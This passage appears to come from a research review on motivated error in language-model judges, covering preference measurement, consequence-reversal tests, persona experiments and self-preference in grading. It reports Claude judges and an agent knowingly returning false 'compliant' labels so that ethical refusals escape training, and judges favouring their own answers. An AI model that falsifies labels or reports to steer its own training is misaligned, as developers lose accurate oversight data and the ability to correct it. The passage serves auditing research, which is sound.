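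The method assumes that the probability a model reports is close to the one it acts on. Yamin and colleagues checked this in several ways. Adding random noise that shifted the probabilities by about 10% changed the median cost ratios by at most 2.5%. Averaging five reports of each probability changed the ratios by less than 2%, and asking for the probability in a prompt that also specified the costs of errors gave very similar results. These checks make random misreporting an unlikely source of error, but they are less informative about whether a model consistently reports one probability and acts on another.

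The models described their own costs poorly. The table shows the share of each model's decisions that matched the lowest-cost action, calculated from the costs the model reported and from the costs fitted to its decisions. The last column shows the share under refitted costs when the prompt included the model's own earlier probability.

| Model | Self-reported costs | Fitted costs | Fitted costs, own probability supplied |
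|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 82.2% | 86.9% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 74.6% | 100.0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% | 85.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% | 94.5% |

The fitted costs have an advantage in this comparison because the program chose them to match these same decisions. Some models also deferred almost every time in some settings, which makes their decisions easy to match. Even so, the self-reports matched the decisions poorly. Picking at random among the three possible actions would match a third of the decisions, and the self-reports from GPT-5 with minimal reasoning matched fewer than that. An auditor who asked these models how they weigh errors would often have received a wrong answer.

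The last column is directly relevant to whether preferences and reasoning are independent. A model that receives its own probability estimate learns nothing new about the patient, so if it had already been using that estimate, its decisions and the fitted costs should have stayed much the same. But the fitted costs changed substantially, and the models deferred less, as if they had become more averse to deferring. Either the models had not been using their reported probabilities in the original decisions, or seeing a number in the prompt changed how they weighed the outcomes. A model might treat the number as a sign that the user expects a definite answer.

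Yamin and colleagues also tested whether a change in beliefs alone could explain how models responded when given the correct probability. They predicted how much each model's decisions would improve if its costs stayed fixed, and these predictions had a weak negative correlation with the actual improvements (−0.26). When they let the costs change too, the correlation rose to 0.75. Instructions that specified the costs worked more as intended. Predictions that changed only the costs had a correlation of 0.56 with the actual improvements if they assumed that the model fully adopted the requested costs, and 0.91 if they used costs fitted to its new decisions. The 0.75 and 0.91 are somewhat inflated because both predictions relied on fits to the same decisions that produced the improvements. Still, an intervention meant to correct only a model's beliefs also changed its apparent preferences,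 which is some evidence that the two are entangled.

### Do preferred outcomes improve a model's work?

Zhou and Ackerman asked whether the outcomes a model ranks highly would motivate it to work better. Their seven models were DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini, GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.5, MiMo V2.5 Pro, Qwen3.5 9B and Qwen3.6 Plus. Each wrote essays, grant proposal abstracts and technical incident reports, and translated Chinese passages into English.

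Each prompt told the model that it was entering a competition and that a sponsor would fund an outcome if its text won. For each comparison, the model wrote two texts on the same task. The two prompts were identical except that one offered an outcome from the top third of that model's own ranking and the other offered one from the bottom third. Three other language models then judged which text was better, without seeing the outcomes. They read each pair in both orders and could declare a tie, and the majority verdict counted.

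If preferred outcomes had no effect, the text written for the preferred outcome should win half of the comparisons that produced a winner. It won 51.2% (95% confidence interval 48.7 to 53.6). Zhou and Ackerman also looked at each of the 28 combinations of model and task separately and found no reliable advantage for the preferred outcome in any of them.

A null result like this could also mean that the judges can't tell good texts from slightly worse ones, or that models can't improve their writing on demand. Zhou and Ackerman therefore ran other comparisons with the same tasks and judges:

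| Text counted as the winner | Compared with | Win rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly ranked outcome | Low-ranked outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6 |
| Highly ranked outcome | Funding for care at a children's hospital | 48.6% | 45.7–51.4 |
| Direct instruction to make a maximum effort | No such instruction | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8 |
| Prompt calls the model "world-class" at the task | Prompt calls it "skilled" | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7 |
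| Harmful cause | No sponsor or cause | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3 |

Directly instructing the models to make an effort had a reliable effect in 25 of the 28 cells. It also changed features that a program can count, such as length. It made incident reports about 66 words longer, whereas a preferred outcome added fewer than two words. The models could evidently write texts that the judges liked better.

Zhou and Ackerman also considered whether the outcomes were too similar in value to make a difference. A larger gap in utility between the two outcomes did not reliably raise the win rate. The tenth of pairs with the largest gaps had the highest win rate, 57.3%, but the rate did not rise steadily as the gap grew. Letting the models reason before writing their essays made no difference either. In additional programming tests, models solved 57.7% of problems with a highly ranked outcome at stake, 59.5%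 with a low-ranked one and 57.3% with none.

A small effect remains possible. The interval for the main comparison extends to 53.6%, and the win rate for grant abstracts was 53.8%, with an interval that barely includes 50%. However, the judges declared a tie in more than half of the 8,400 comparisons, and the win rate excludes ties, so any effect on a typical piece of writing is smaller than the win rates suggest. The evidence is strong that these rankings had little or no influence on how hard the seven models worked on these tasks.

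### What the null result leaves open

Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent choices are not evidence of preferences that affect behaviour in other contexts, and that seemingly misaligned preferences "are not necessarily a safety concern". This seems right for the quality of writing, but is much less clear for motivated error, which concerns the direction of a mistake.

In the writing competition, a model could help its preferred outcome only by writing a better essay, and nothing in the essay favoured one outcome over another. A judge model that labels conversations can affect the outcome directly, because its label decides what happens next. It can act on a preference by changing one word, without extra effort or better writing. A model might do this even if no incentive could make it write a better essay.

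In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that models' preferences predicted which donations they recommended and which requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks. A preference can affect what a model recommends or refuses without changing its effort. Donation advice is also quite similar to the choices researchers use to measure preferences, so the donation result may show only that models answer similar questions consistently.

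Stated consequences did affect the models' writing when the cause was harmful. When the models were told in one sentence of the prompt that winning would fund something harmful, their texts won only 40.5% of comparisons against texts written with no cause at stake. The effect was largest for grant abstracts, which won 29.9%. Essays, grant abstracts and incident reports also became shorter, by about 15 to 25 words. Zhou and Ackerman removed outright refusals before the analysis, so the models had apparently agreed to write these texts.

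They chose harmful causes that developers had probably trained models to avoid, rather than taking causes from the models' rankings. One explanation is that training against harm produces a strong preference that the rankings of countries and animals don't measure. Another is that the harmful text partly triggers a habit of refusing, which produces a shorter and weaker answer without the model weighing outcomes. The comparison can't distinguish these explanations, and it doesn't show that the models underperformed deliberately.

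For an auditor, the results for harmful causes may be a better guide than the null result. The mislabelling by judge models described earlier concerned refusals to commit fraud, and developers train models heavily on fraud, as they do on harmful causes. A preference of that kind might well affect a model's verdicts even if its ranking of giant pandas and cockroaches had no effect.

Models may also not have believed that a sponsor would save a thousand people from terminal illness because of an essay, which would weaken any incentive. But the harmful causes had an effect in the same kind of fictional competition, so disbelief is probably not the full explanation. Zhou and Ackerman also left out the most advanced models because of the cost, and none of the seven models that wrote essays was a Claude model, the family in which Lynch and colleagues found the mislabelling.

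### Reasoning changes the measured preference

The rankings so far came mostly from choices that models made immediately. If preferences were independent of reasoning, letting a model write out its reasoning first should not change the ranking. Buchanan and Foster (2026) tested this for attitudes to financial risk in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*.

They offered twelve models pairs of investment portfolios, each with an expected return μ and a standard deviation σ, both in per cent. The standard deviation measures how much the return is likely to vary. The model had to answer with a single letter, A or B. For models with public weights, Buchanan and Foster did not need to count repeated choices. They could read the internal scores that determine the probability of each letter, and the difference between the two scores gives the strength of the preference directly. They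 described the preference with this utility:

*V* = μ − β(σ² + μ²)

A larger β means a stronger aversion to risk, and a β of zero means only the expected return matters. Every model had a positive β, between about 0.003 and 0.011. To check the method, Buchanan and Foster trained copies of one model towards β values of 0.0001 and 0.0045, and their estimates matched both almost exactly.

They then let four of the models explain their reasoning before choosing. The table gives β and a measure of position bias, which is positive if the model leans towards option A and negative if it leans towards option B.

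| Model | β, immediate answer | β, after reasoning | Position bias, immediate | Position bias, after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0091 | 0.0050 | 0.17 | 2.63 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.0114 | 0.0065 | 0.38 | 1.52 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0079 | 0.0097 | 0.72 | 2.13 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.0031 | 0.0039 | 0.31 | −1.14 |

Changes of this size can reverse a decision. For example, the Llama model might have to choose between a portfolio with a return of 6% and a standard deviation of 20%, and a riskier one with a return of 12% and a standard deviation of 35%. With the model's immediate β of 0.0091, the safer portfolio has a utility of 2.0 and the riskier one −0.5, so the model leans towards the safer one. With its β after reasoning, the utilities are 3.8 and 5.2, so it leans towards the riskier one.

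Buchanan and Foster found that reasoning lowered the estimated risk aversion of two models and raised it in the other two. They give no standard errors for the estimates after reasoning. Rewording the prompt alone could change β at least as much. Presenting the options in a compact format reduced the estimate for Ministral from 0.0114 to 0.0043, and for Llama from 0.0091 to almost zero. It is therefore unclear whether the content of the reasoning changed the estimates or whether almost any change to the prompt would have done so.

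The position bias grew in all four models, and in Qwen3 8B it switched from the first option to the second. Buchanan and Foster suggest that the reasoning traces may rationalise the model's lean towards one position rather than correct it. That would resemble motivated reasoning in form, although a lean towards the letter A is hardly a preference about outcomes. They did not analyse the traces, so this is a guess.

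When the models answered immediately, position mattered mainly in close decisions. When one portfolio was better in both return and risk, position never decided the choice in 1,260 comparisons. It decided 14% of choices that involved a trade-off between return and risk, and 42% of those where the two portfolios had about equal utility. Auditors looking for the influence of a preference should probably also concentrate on close cases, and check that position or wording does not explain the result.

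Zhou and Ackerman's null result for essays is also harder to interpret because reasoning can change measured preferences. They appear to have fitted the rankings with reasoning switched off, then reused them when the models reasoned before writing. A model may rank the outcomes differently when it reasons, so some of the "preferred" outcomes may not have been the ones it preferred while writing. This is unlikely to matter when one outcome saves a thousand people and the other saves one, but it could matter for political policies. Refitting the policy rankings with reasoning switched on would show whether it does.

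## Judging experiments in which only the consequence changes

A consequence test, unlike the writing competitions, can be used to find out whether a preference affects a model's verdicts. A judge model labels the same material several times, and the experimenter changes only the consequence of the verdict.

### How the test works

1. The experimenter collects material with a known correct label and writes a rubric for assigning it.
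2. The standard prompt contains the material, the rubric and a sentence about what will happen to items that receive one of the two labels.
3. In the reversed prompt, the same thing happens to items that receive the other label. A third prompt leaves the sentence out.
4. The judge labels all the material many times with each prompt, and the experimenter counts the wrong labels.

Nothing else differs between the prompts, so if the error rate changes by more than chance would allow, the sentence must have changed it.

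Comparing the standard prompt with the reversed one is more informative than removing the sentence about training. Any such sentence makes a prompt longer and more serious, which might affect the labels regardless of what the sentence says. The standard and reversed prompts are equally long and about equally serious, so these effects should largely cancel out.

To interpret such a change as a preference, we must still assume that the sentence doesn't affect what the judge believes about the rubric or the task.

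### Refusals that Claude judges mislabelled

While reading audit transcripts, Lynch and colleagues noticed that a Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge had mislabelled cases in which Claude models stopped or delayed experiments meant to harm fictional AI subjects. To test this, they assembled 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 refuses an instruction on ethical grounds. In ten, the operator wants help with experiments that would distress AI models, and in the other eight, with surveillance or political classification of citizens.

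The judge had to say whether the model followed its operator's instructions, and the correct label was always "non-compliant". In the standard prompt, transcripts labelled "non-compliant" would be used as negative examples to discourage similar behaviour in future models. The reversed prompt gave that use to transcripts labelled "compliant" instead. The third prompt gave no use for the labels, but still described the judge as an automated classifier in its own developer's training pipeline. Each judge made 90 calls with each prompt.

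The table shows the share of calls in which each Claude judge wrongly returned "compliant". For the last column, Lynch and colleagues also deleted the line about the training pipeline.

| Judge | Standard prompt | No stated use | No stated use, no pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 85.6% | 27.8% | not tested |
| Opus 4.8 | 74.4% | 18.9% | 15.6% |
| Opus 4.7 | 83.3% | 25.6% | 8.9% |
| Opus 4.6 | 62.2% | 22.2% | 18.9% |
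| Sonnet 4.6 | 82.2% | 38.9% | 51.1% |

With the reversed prompt, the error rate fell to 16.7% for Mythos Preview and 3.3% for Opus 4.8. Judges from other companies made far fewer errors with the standard prompt: 14.4% for Kimi K2.6, 12.2% for DeepSeek V4, 11.1% for GPT-5.5 and 1.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Lynch and colleagues warn against reading this as a ranking of companies. They chose transcripts about topics Claude models often treat as morally important, and did not search equally hard for topics that might sway a GPT or Gemini judge. The model under review was also a Claude in every transcript, so some of the difference between companies could come from judges favouring models from their own family. Comparing one judge with itself across the three prompts avoids these problems.

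Technical settings can also hide the effect. With a limit of 10,000 tokens (the fragments in which a model produces text), Opus 4.8 mislabelled only 50.0% of calls, because some of its deliberations ran past the limit and ended without a label. Raising the limit to 32,000 tokens let it finish, and the rate rose to 74.4%. The deliberations that had been cut off disproportionately led to wrong labels, so an auditor who drops incomplete answers may underestimate the problem.

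### Working through the Mythos figures

The percentages for Mythos Preview correspond to 77 wrong labels out of 90 with the standard prompt, 25 with no stated use and 15 with the reversed prompt.

Stating that "non-compliant" transcripts would be negative examples therefore added a net 52 errors, about two-thirds of the 77. If the statement also prevented some errors, it must have caused more than 52 new ones.

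The 25 errors with no stated use need a different explanation. The prompt still mentioned a training pipeline, so Mythos might have inferred that the labels would discourage refusals. But deleting that line from the prompts of four other Claude judges made a clear difference only for Opus 4.7. Lynch and colleagues also read some of the traces behind the errors with no stated use, and found none in which the judge gave the label's likely use as a reason. The judges usually exploited a loophole in the rubric, either by reinterpreting the refusal as obedience to a higher-level instruction or a safety norm, or by pointing out that the model had escalated its concerns to the right person.

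These errors could be ordinary mistakes, but a preference may still have influenced them. A judge might favour giving well-intentioned refusals the more flattering label, whatever happens to the label afterwards. It would then read the rubric generously with all three prompts, so changing only the consequence would not reveal the preference. An auditor could test for it by adding transcripts in which a model refuses a harmless instruction for a silly reason. A judge that simply misunderstands "compliant" should mislabel those too.

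Some of the 15 errors that remained with the reversed prompt may not be errors. Lynch and colleagues labelled the transcripts by hand, and judges from two other companies agreed with their labels. But Lynch and colleagues accept that "compliant" is defensible for a handful of transcripts in which the model escalated a concern or followed a later instruction. If each transcript accounted for five of the 90 calls, three such transcripts labelled "compliant" every time would produce 15 errors.

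### How much 90 calls can show

Lynch and colleagues calculated 95% confidence intervals by resampling the 90 calls, which treats each call as independent evidence. But a judge that mislabels a transcript once is likely to mislabel it again, so five calls on one transcript provide less evidence than one call on each of five transcripts.

A standard correction estimates how many independent calls the data are worth:

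effective number = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

Here *n* is the total number of calls, *m* the number per transcript, and ρ the correlation between labels for the same transcript. With 90 calls and five per transcript, the effective number of calls is 90 if the correlation is 0, 30 if it is 0.5, and 18 if it is 1. The table gives approximate 95% margins for correlations of 0 and 1, calculated from the published rates.

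| Comparison | Difference in error rate | Margin with 90 independent calls | Margin with 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, standard and reversed | 68.9 points | ±11 | ±24 |
| Mythos Preview, standard and no stated use | 57.8 points | ±12 | ±26 |
| Mythos Preview, no stated use and reversed | 11.1 points | ±12 | ±27 |
| Opus 4.8, standard and reversed | 71.1 points | ±10 | ±22 |
| Opus 4.8, no stated use and reversed | 15.6 points | ±9 | ±20 |

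These margins are calculated as if each prompt had its own set of transcripts, but the judges read the same 18 for every prompt, which would normally make the comparisons more precise. The difference between the standard and reversed prompts is much larger than the margin even in the worst case. It is unclear whether Mythos made fewer errors with the reversed prompt than with no stated use, and for Opus 4.8 the answer depends on the correlation.

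A few odd transcripts can't explain the main result either. Mythos made 62 more errors with the standard prompt than with the reversed one. With five calls per transcript, each transcript can add at most five to that difference, so at least 13 of the 18 transcripts must have produced more errors with the standard prompt.

More calls on the same transcripts would give a better estimate for these 18 but would reveal little about other material, because the transcripts cover only two themes and one refusing model. An auditor who wants to know whether a judge can be trusted with refusals to write fake reviews, for example, needs transcripts on that subject.

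### A stricter rubric

Lynch and colleagues then tried a rubric with fewer loopholes. It classed a model that refused, delayed or questioned an instruction as "non-compliant", even if its reasons were ethical.

With this rubric and the standard prompt, the error rate for Mythos Preview fell from 85.6% to 6.7%, but the model mostly stopped giving labels. It returned no valid label in 68 of the 90 calls and the correct label in 16, compared with at most 13 correct labels under the original rubric. Most of the missing labels from Claude judges were deliberate refusals to take part. Opus 4.8, by contrast, gave 83 correct labels and one invalid answer.

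The change in Mythos's behaviour suggests that many of its earlier errors depended on having an arguable reading of the rubric, much as Kunda's account predicts.

The refusals are also evidence against the more innocent explanation raised earlier, that a judge takes the stated use of a label as a clue to its meaning. In the stricter rubric, "non-compliant" explicitly includes ethical refusals, so a judge with no objection to the outcome could simply apply the definition. But in one trace, Opus 4.6 acknowledged that the refusal it was judging was technically "non-compliant" and then declined to contribute to a pipeline that would train models to comply with surveillance requests.

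Claude judges still returned wrong labels in 6.7% to 23.3% of calls. Closing one loophole sometimes led a judge to use another. In one case, Sonnet 4.6 interpreted "genuine operator" as Anthropic, whose guidelines the refusing model had followed.

### An option to abstain

Lynch and colleagues also let the judges answer "decline to label". With the original rubric, the Claude judges mostly chose this option, and none returned the correct label. With the standard prompt, Mythos Preview still gave the wrong label in 4.4% of calls, Opus 4.8 in 16.7% and Sonnet 4.6 in 26.7%. With the reversed prompt, no Claude judge mislabelled more than 3.3% of calls.

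The remaining errors are the study's clearest evidence of a preference about the consequence. A forced choice between two labels can't explain them, because the judge was allowed to decline. In one trace, Opus 4.8 considered declining but returned "compliant" after reasoning that the consequences mattered more than a narrow reading of the question.

Abstention is only a partial remedy. If only transcripts labelled "non-compliant" become negative examples, a judge that abstains keeps a refusal out of that set, just as one that returns "compliant" does. A developer who discards the unlabelled transcripts ends up with much the same training data either way. But when a judge abstains, the developer can see which transcripts have no label and send them to a person or another judge. An auditor should therefore report abstentions separately for each prompt. If a judge abstains far more often when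 the correct label would discourage refusals, the preference is still affecting the data.

Other models rarely abstained. GPT-5.5 never did and labelled 86.7% of calls correctly, while Gemini 3.1 Pro abstained on 8.9% and labelled 87.8% correctly. Kimi K2.6 abstained on 10.0%, but labelled only 56.7% correctly and often gave no valid answer.

### Auditing agents

A judge in a real pipeline may complete a long task before it gives a verdict. Lynch and colleagues tested this with Petri, a tool in which one model, the auditor, runs a simulated scenario to see how another model behaves. They asked the auditor to finish with a report and a "compliant" or "non-compliant" label, and told it that models labelled "non-compliant" would be retrained to remove their refusals.

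Each auditor model made ten runs with each version of the consequence. With the standard version, Opus 4.6 gave the wrong label in all ten runs, Sonnet 4.6 in seven and GPT-5.4 in none. With the reversed version, none of the 30 runs produced a wrong label. These rates are very rough, since the 95% interval for seven errors in ten runs is about 40% to 89%.

In one run, the Opus 4.6 auditor repeatedly pressed a model to restart a batch of experiments, and the model refused each time. The auditor described this accurately in its report but labelled the model "compliant" because the model had followed a project instruction to pause and check with a researcher. A reader could have worked out the correct label from the report.

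This experiment is less tightly controlled than the one with fixed transcripts because every run produces a new conversation, and an auditor that knows the consequence in advance might conduct it differently. The comparison therefore covers the whole audit, not only the final judgement.

Lynch and colleagues also describe individual runs in which a coding agent had to label transcripts before a training deadline. Opus 4.7 read the pipeline's documentation, recognised that "non-compliant" labels would train against refusals, and submitted "compliant" labels instead. Gemini 3.1 Pro tried to delay the process by authorised means, then kept its labels accurate. GPT-5.5 labelled the refusals correctly and declined to help further.

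### Error or protest

When a judge acknowledges that the literal answer is "non-compliant" but returns "compliant", its answer is knowingly false. This is still a motivated error in the broad sense, because a preference decided the label. One could also see the label as a protest against a pipeline that would train models to assist with surveillance.

A protest usually needs someone to notice it, though, and an automated pipeline that collects the label may discard the trace, so the developers would see only a confident verdict. The judge could also have objected openly in the one-sentence explanation that the prompt requested after the label.

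Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* gives Claude grounds for refusing some of this work. It lists surveillance of political dissidents among illegitimate uses of power, and asks Claude not to help with such uses even if Anthropic makes the request. But it expects Claude to object openly. Claude may keep its reasons to itself, provided it is "transparent about the fact that it isn't helping". It should basically never lie to or actively deceive anyone it deals with, and its final answer should not contradict its completed reasoning. The judge may therefore decline to label, but may not return a label it believes is false.

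The constitution makes an exception for performative statements, such as lines in a role play, which both sides know don't express the speaker's own view. A label in a training pipeline doesn't qualify, because the developers would take it as a real assessment. Claude's confidence that the refusal was right wouldn't justify the label either, since under the constitution Claude should not undermine human oversight even when it is confident in its reasoning.

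Some judges doubted that the request was legitimate. One Sonnet 4.6 trace called it "a sophisticated attack on the training pipeline itself", and an Opus 4.7 trace described the framing as an attempt to manipulate its training. The published traces are summaries of the models' raw reasoning, so the wording may not be theirs. These doubts are a problem for the consequence test because a judge may trust the standard and reversed prompts to different degrees. A prompt that discourages ethical refusals looks more like an attack than one that encourages them. Part of the effect could therefore come from the judge's belief about who is asking, though that belief would not explain why a suspicious judge returned a false label when it could have declined.

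### Stakes that never reverse

In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) told judge models what would happen to the model whose answers they were grading. The 1,520 responses came from two safety benchmarks, HarmBench and WildGuard, and a general one, MT-Bench. They included clearly safe answers, openly harmful ones, refusals, and borderline answers that presented harmful information in an innocent tone.

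Three judges, Qwen2.5-72B, DeepSeek-V3 and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, labelled every response "safe" or "unsafe" under each of four prompts. One prompt mentioned no stakes. In the others, low scores would lead to retraining, low scores would lead to permanent removal, or high scores would lead to deployment to millions of users. This gave 18,240 judgements.

The largest change on the two safety benchmarks was for borderline HarmBench answers. DeepSeek-R1 labelled 33.1% of them "unsafe" with no stakes and 23.3% when high scores would lead to deployment. Since this is the most extreme of 72 results, it probably overstates the effect. Gupta and colleagues report average changes of between −2.2 and −3.5 percentage points across the two benchmarks, but recalculating the averages from their detailed results gives −0.3 to −2.6.

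They conclude that stakes reliably make judges more lenient, and count 58 of the 72 results as lenient, including those with no change. The detailed results show 46 changes towards leniency, 16 towards strictness and 10 with no change. Almost all the consistency in the shift towards leniency comes from HarmBench. On WildGuard, 16 results moved towards leniency and 13 towards strictness. On MT-Bench, which the count leaves out, all three judges labelled refusals "unsafe" more often with every kind of stakes, although DeepSeek-R1 judged only about ten refusals.

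Leniency is also not always an error. A judge that stops labelling safe answers "unsafe" has become more accurate, and the correct label for a borderline answer is debatable. Openly harmful answers are a clearer test because they should always be labelled "unsafe". On HarmBench, the change for these answers ranged from −5.3 to +2.7 points. The effect on such answers may be real, but it is small and inconsistent.

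Gupta and colleagues expected judges to become stricter when high scores would lead to deployment, since a mistake could then affect millions of people. They found leniency instead and call it a paradox, but it is one only if the judge's main preference is to protect the public. A judge that preferred to help the model under review would be lenient in all three cases, because a "safe" verdict helps that model each time. A prompt in which high scores lead to removal would better test for this preference.

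Without such a reversal, the study can't separate a preference from a general effect of the added text. Each prompt with stakes contained an extra passage, marked "IMPORTANT CONTEXT", that described the purpose of the evaluation before it mentioned any consequence. Judges can lean towards approval even when there are no stakes. *Judging the Judges* (2024) estimated that most of the judge models it tested tended to mark answers "correct" when they weren't applying the grading criteria properly. For Llama 2 70B, the estimated probability of a "correct" mark in such cases was 0.99. Extra text that distracts a judge from the criteria could therefore increase approvals without the judge favouring any outcome.

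### What the traces mentioned

Gupta and colleagues searched the DeepSeek-R1 traces for signs that the judge had considered the stakes. They report none in 4,560 judgements and conclude that reading traces cannot detect the bias.

A count of exactly zero is surprising because the search terms included everyday words such as "consequence" and "production", and the phrase "I need to be careful". At least a few of these would probably appear in thousands of traces about weapons, drugs and other dangerous subjects, whether or not the judge was thinking about the stakes. The search program may not have received the full traces. Running it on a few traces known to contain the terms would have tested this, but the paper reports no such check.

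Even if the count is right, most of the traces are uninformative. The average change was two or three points, so the stakes probably had no effect on the great majority of verdicts, and the traces for those verdicts need not mention the stakes. The useful traces are the few from responses whose verdict changed, and some of those verdicts would have changed anyway because the experimenters ran DeepSeek-R1 with random sampling.

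Several published traces from the mislabelling study, by contrast, contain long discussions of the training consequence, which a monitor could have caught. The two studies used different models and tasks, and the effect on Claude judges was many times larger, so the results don't necessarily conflict.

### Protecting refusals or protecting the model under review

In both studies, judges avoided verdicts that would count against the behaviour under review. In the mislabelling study, reversing the consequence gives good evidence that its direction matters, and the traces suggest that Claude judges preferred to preserve ethical refusals. But all 18 transcripts contain refusals, so a judge with a preference against using any model's behaviour as a negative example would also return "compliant" with the standard prompt and "non-compliant" with the reversed one.

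Transcripts in which a model obeys a harmful instruction would separate the two preferences. Their correct label is "compliant", and a judge that prefers future models to refuse has a reason to get them into the negative examples.

| What the judge favours | Its label for harmful obedience, standard prompt | Its label for harmful obedience, reversed prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Future models that refuse unethical instructions | "non-compliant" (wrong) | "compliant" (correct) |
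| Sparing the model under review | "compliant" (correct) | "non-compliant" (wrong) |

Adding cases in which a model obeyed or refused a harmless instruction would show whether the judge responds to the ethics of the case at all. If the judge's errors followed the penalised label just as closely when the model had refused to sort a spreadsheet, concern about surveillance or AI welfare could not explain them.

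## Experiments that swap identities, personas and authorship

These experiments change who gains from a verdict, whereas consequence tests change what happens after it. The model receives the same headline, essay or table of scores twice, but the experimenter changes the identity the prompt gives the model, the author named on the text, or the model's side in a decision. If only the evidence mattered, the conclusion would stay the same.

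The swap, like a change of consequence, can alter a model's beliefs as well as its preferences. A prompt that tells a model to answer as a gun owner may give it a gun owner's beliefs about crime along with a gun owner's interests.

### Personas assigned by a prompt

In *Persona-Assigned Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Motivated Reasoning*, Dash, Reymond and colleagues (2026) gave eight models eight personas based on four political and socio-demographic attributes. The models then judged whether news headlines were true and evaluated numerical scientific evidence, two tasks taken from earlier studies of people.

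Models assigned a persona were up to 9% worse at telling true headlines from false ones than the same models without one. Those given a political persona were up to 90% more likely to evaluate evidence on gun control correctly when the correct reading agreed with the persona's politics. Prompts intended to remove the bias were largely ineffective.

Both figures are maximums, so the typical effect is smaller. The 90% is a relative increase, so it could mean a rise from 30% correct to 57%, or from 10% to 19%. The result on headlines would not show motivated reasoning by itself, because adopting a persona might make a model worse at everything. The gun-control result is stronger evidence, because accuracy depended on which answer suited the persona.

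It is less clear whether this motivated reasoning is the model's own. A model asked to answer as a partisan may correctly predict that a partisan would misread the table. It would then be portraying the partisan's bias. This might also explain why the debiasing prompts had so little effect, since a request to reason carefully doesn't cancel the request to answer as a partisan.

### Four human studies repeated with models

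In *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, Pate, He and colleagues (2026) repeated four political studies, published between 2013 and 2016, with ten models from five developers. They used the original information and questions, without personas. In one of the original studies, people read about a US energy law. Those who expected to have to justify their party affiliation moved towards their party's position, while those who expected to have to justify their opinion did not differ from a control group.

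Pate and colleagues used Kendall's tau to compare the average answers of models and people across the conditions of each study. Tau is 1 if both sets of answers rank the conditions in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if one order reverses the other. Of the 22 correlations they could calculate for opinions, only three were statistically significant, and the highest was 0.53. On the energy law, the models' answers moved in the same direction as people's in 36% to 71% of conditions.

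The models also connected arguments to opinions less consistently than people did. When people rated the arguments for a policy as stronger, their support usually rose too, with a tau of 0.79 in one study and 0.90 in another. The most consistent model, o3-mini, reached 0.67 and 0.66.

So many answers were missing that only three models qualified for all four studies, and Claude Haiku 4.5 qualified for none. In the energy study, three models' non-response rates depended on the motivational cue, and an analysis of only the completed answers would miss this effect.

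These results show that cues which motivate people don't reliably produce the human pattern in models. We can learn little from them about preferences that models acquired in training. A reminder of party loyalty can hardly motivate a model that has no party. Pate and colleagues had to choose a comparison group for that cue, and they chose Democrats because most models lean left. The correlations also combine responses to motivational cues with responses to facts and arguments.

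Pate and colleagues added demographic personas in one study, but the models still failed to reproduce the human results. This result doesn't directly contradict Dash and colleagues, who measured errors against a correct answer. A persona could bias a model's errors without making its average opinions resemble those of a human sample.

### Judges that favour their own answers

A model that judges its own work can favour it even when no prompt gives it a reason to. Researchers call this self-preference, but it is difficult to measure because the judge's answer may be better. If a judge picks its own answer in 80% of comparisons and impartial experts pick that answer equally often, the judge's 80% rate is not evidence of bias.

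One control is to ask outside judges about the same answers. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) used three other language models as "gold" judges for this purpose, while acknowledging that more capable ones might have given more accurate measurements. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, applied a similar idea to eight recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen. Each model answered 620 questions from practising US physicians, then ranked all eight answers to each question without knowing who wrote them. For each answer, the bias is:

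average rank from the seven other judges − rank from the model that wrote it

On average, judges ranked their own answers 1.22 positions higher than the other judges did, out of a possible seven. All eight judges showed some bias. The table gives approximate ranks for three of them, calculated from the published averages and win rates.

| Judge | Rank from the other judges | Rank from itself | Bias |
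|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.7 | 1.7 | 2.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 7.0 | 6.7 | 0.3 |

Opus preferred its own answer in 99.4% of comparisons with a competitor, and the Qwen model preferred its own in 18.8%. These win rates alone are a misleading measure of bias, because they make Opus look the most biased and Qwen unbiased. The other judges also ranked Opus highly, so its measured bias of 1.0 could not have been much larger. The table therefore doesn't show that Opus is less inclined to favour itself than GPT-5.6 Sol.

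The outside judges aren't neutral either, because whenever one of them ranks its own answer higher, it pushes others down. With eight answers, this should inflate the average bias by about a seventh, so the underlying figure is probably nearer 1.07.

Removing the scoring criteria left the judges' bias towards their own work almost unchanged, at 1.26 positions on a sample of 100 questions. The bias was smaller in simulated consultations with patients, between 0.53 and 0.62. The judges showed it even without seeing the models' names, and revealing the names on 200 of the medical questions slightly reduced it, from 1.24 to 1.15.

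A shared standard of quality could explain this without any preference for winning. A model that treats thoroughness as the mark of a good answer will tend to write thorough answers and rank thorough answers highly, whoever wrote them. Judges also favoured answers from their own model family by 1.27 positions, though this average includes the judges' own answers. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) excludes judges' own answers, so it measures only family preference. The physicians' review is incomplete, so it is unknown which of the medical judges were right.

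### How much self-preference survives stricter controls

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, considered another explanation. A judge that can't solve a problem may also be unable to recognise the solution, and will then sometimes vote for its own wrong answer by chance. They tested this as follows:

1. Find questions on which the judge's own answer was wrong or inferior.
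2. Measure how likely the judge is to prefer that answer to a better one.
3. Replace the judge's answer with another model's wrong or inferior answer and measure again.
4. Subtract the second probability from the first.

On the multiple-choice test MMLU, for example, Llama 3.3 70B gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 65.4%. Only 23.3 percentage points of this remained after the subtraction.

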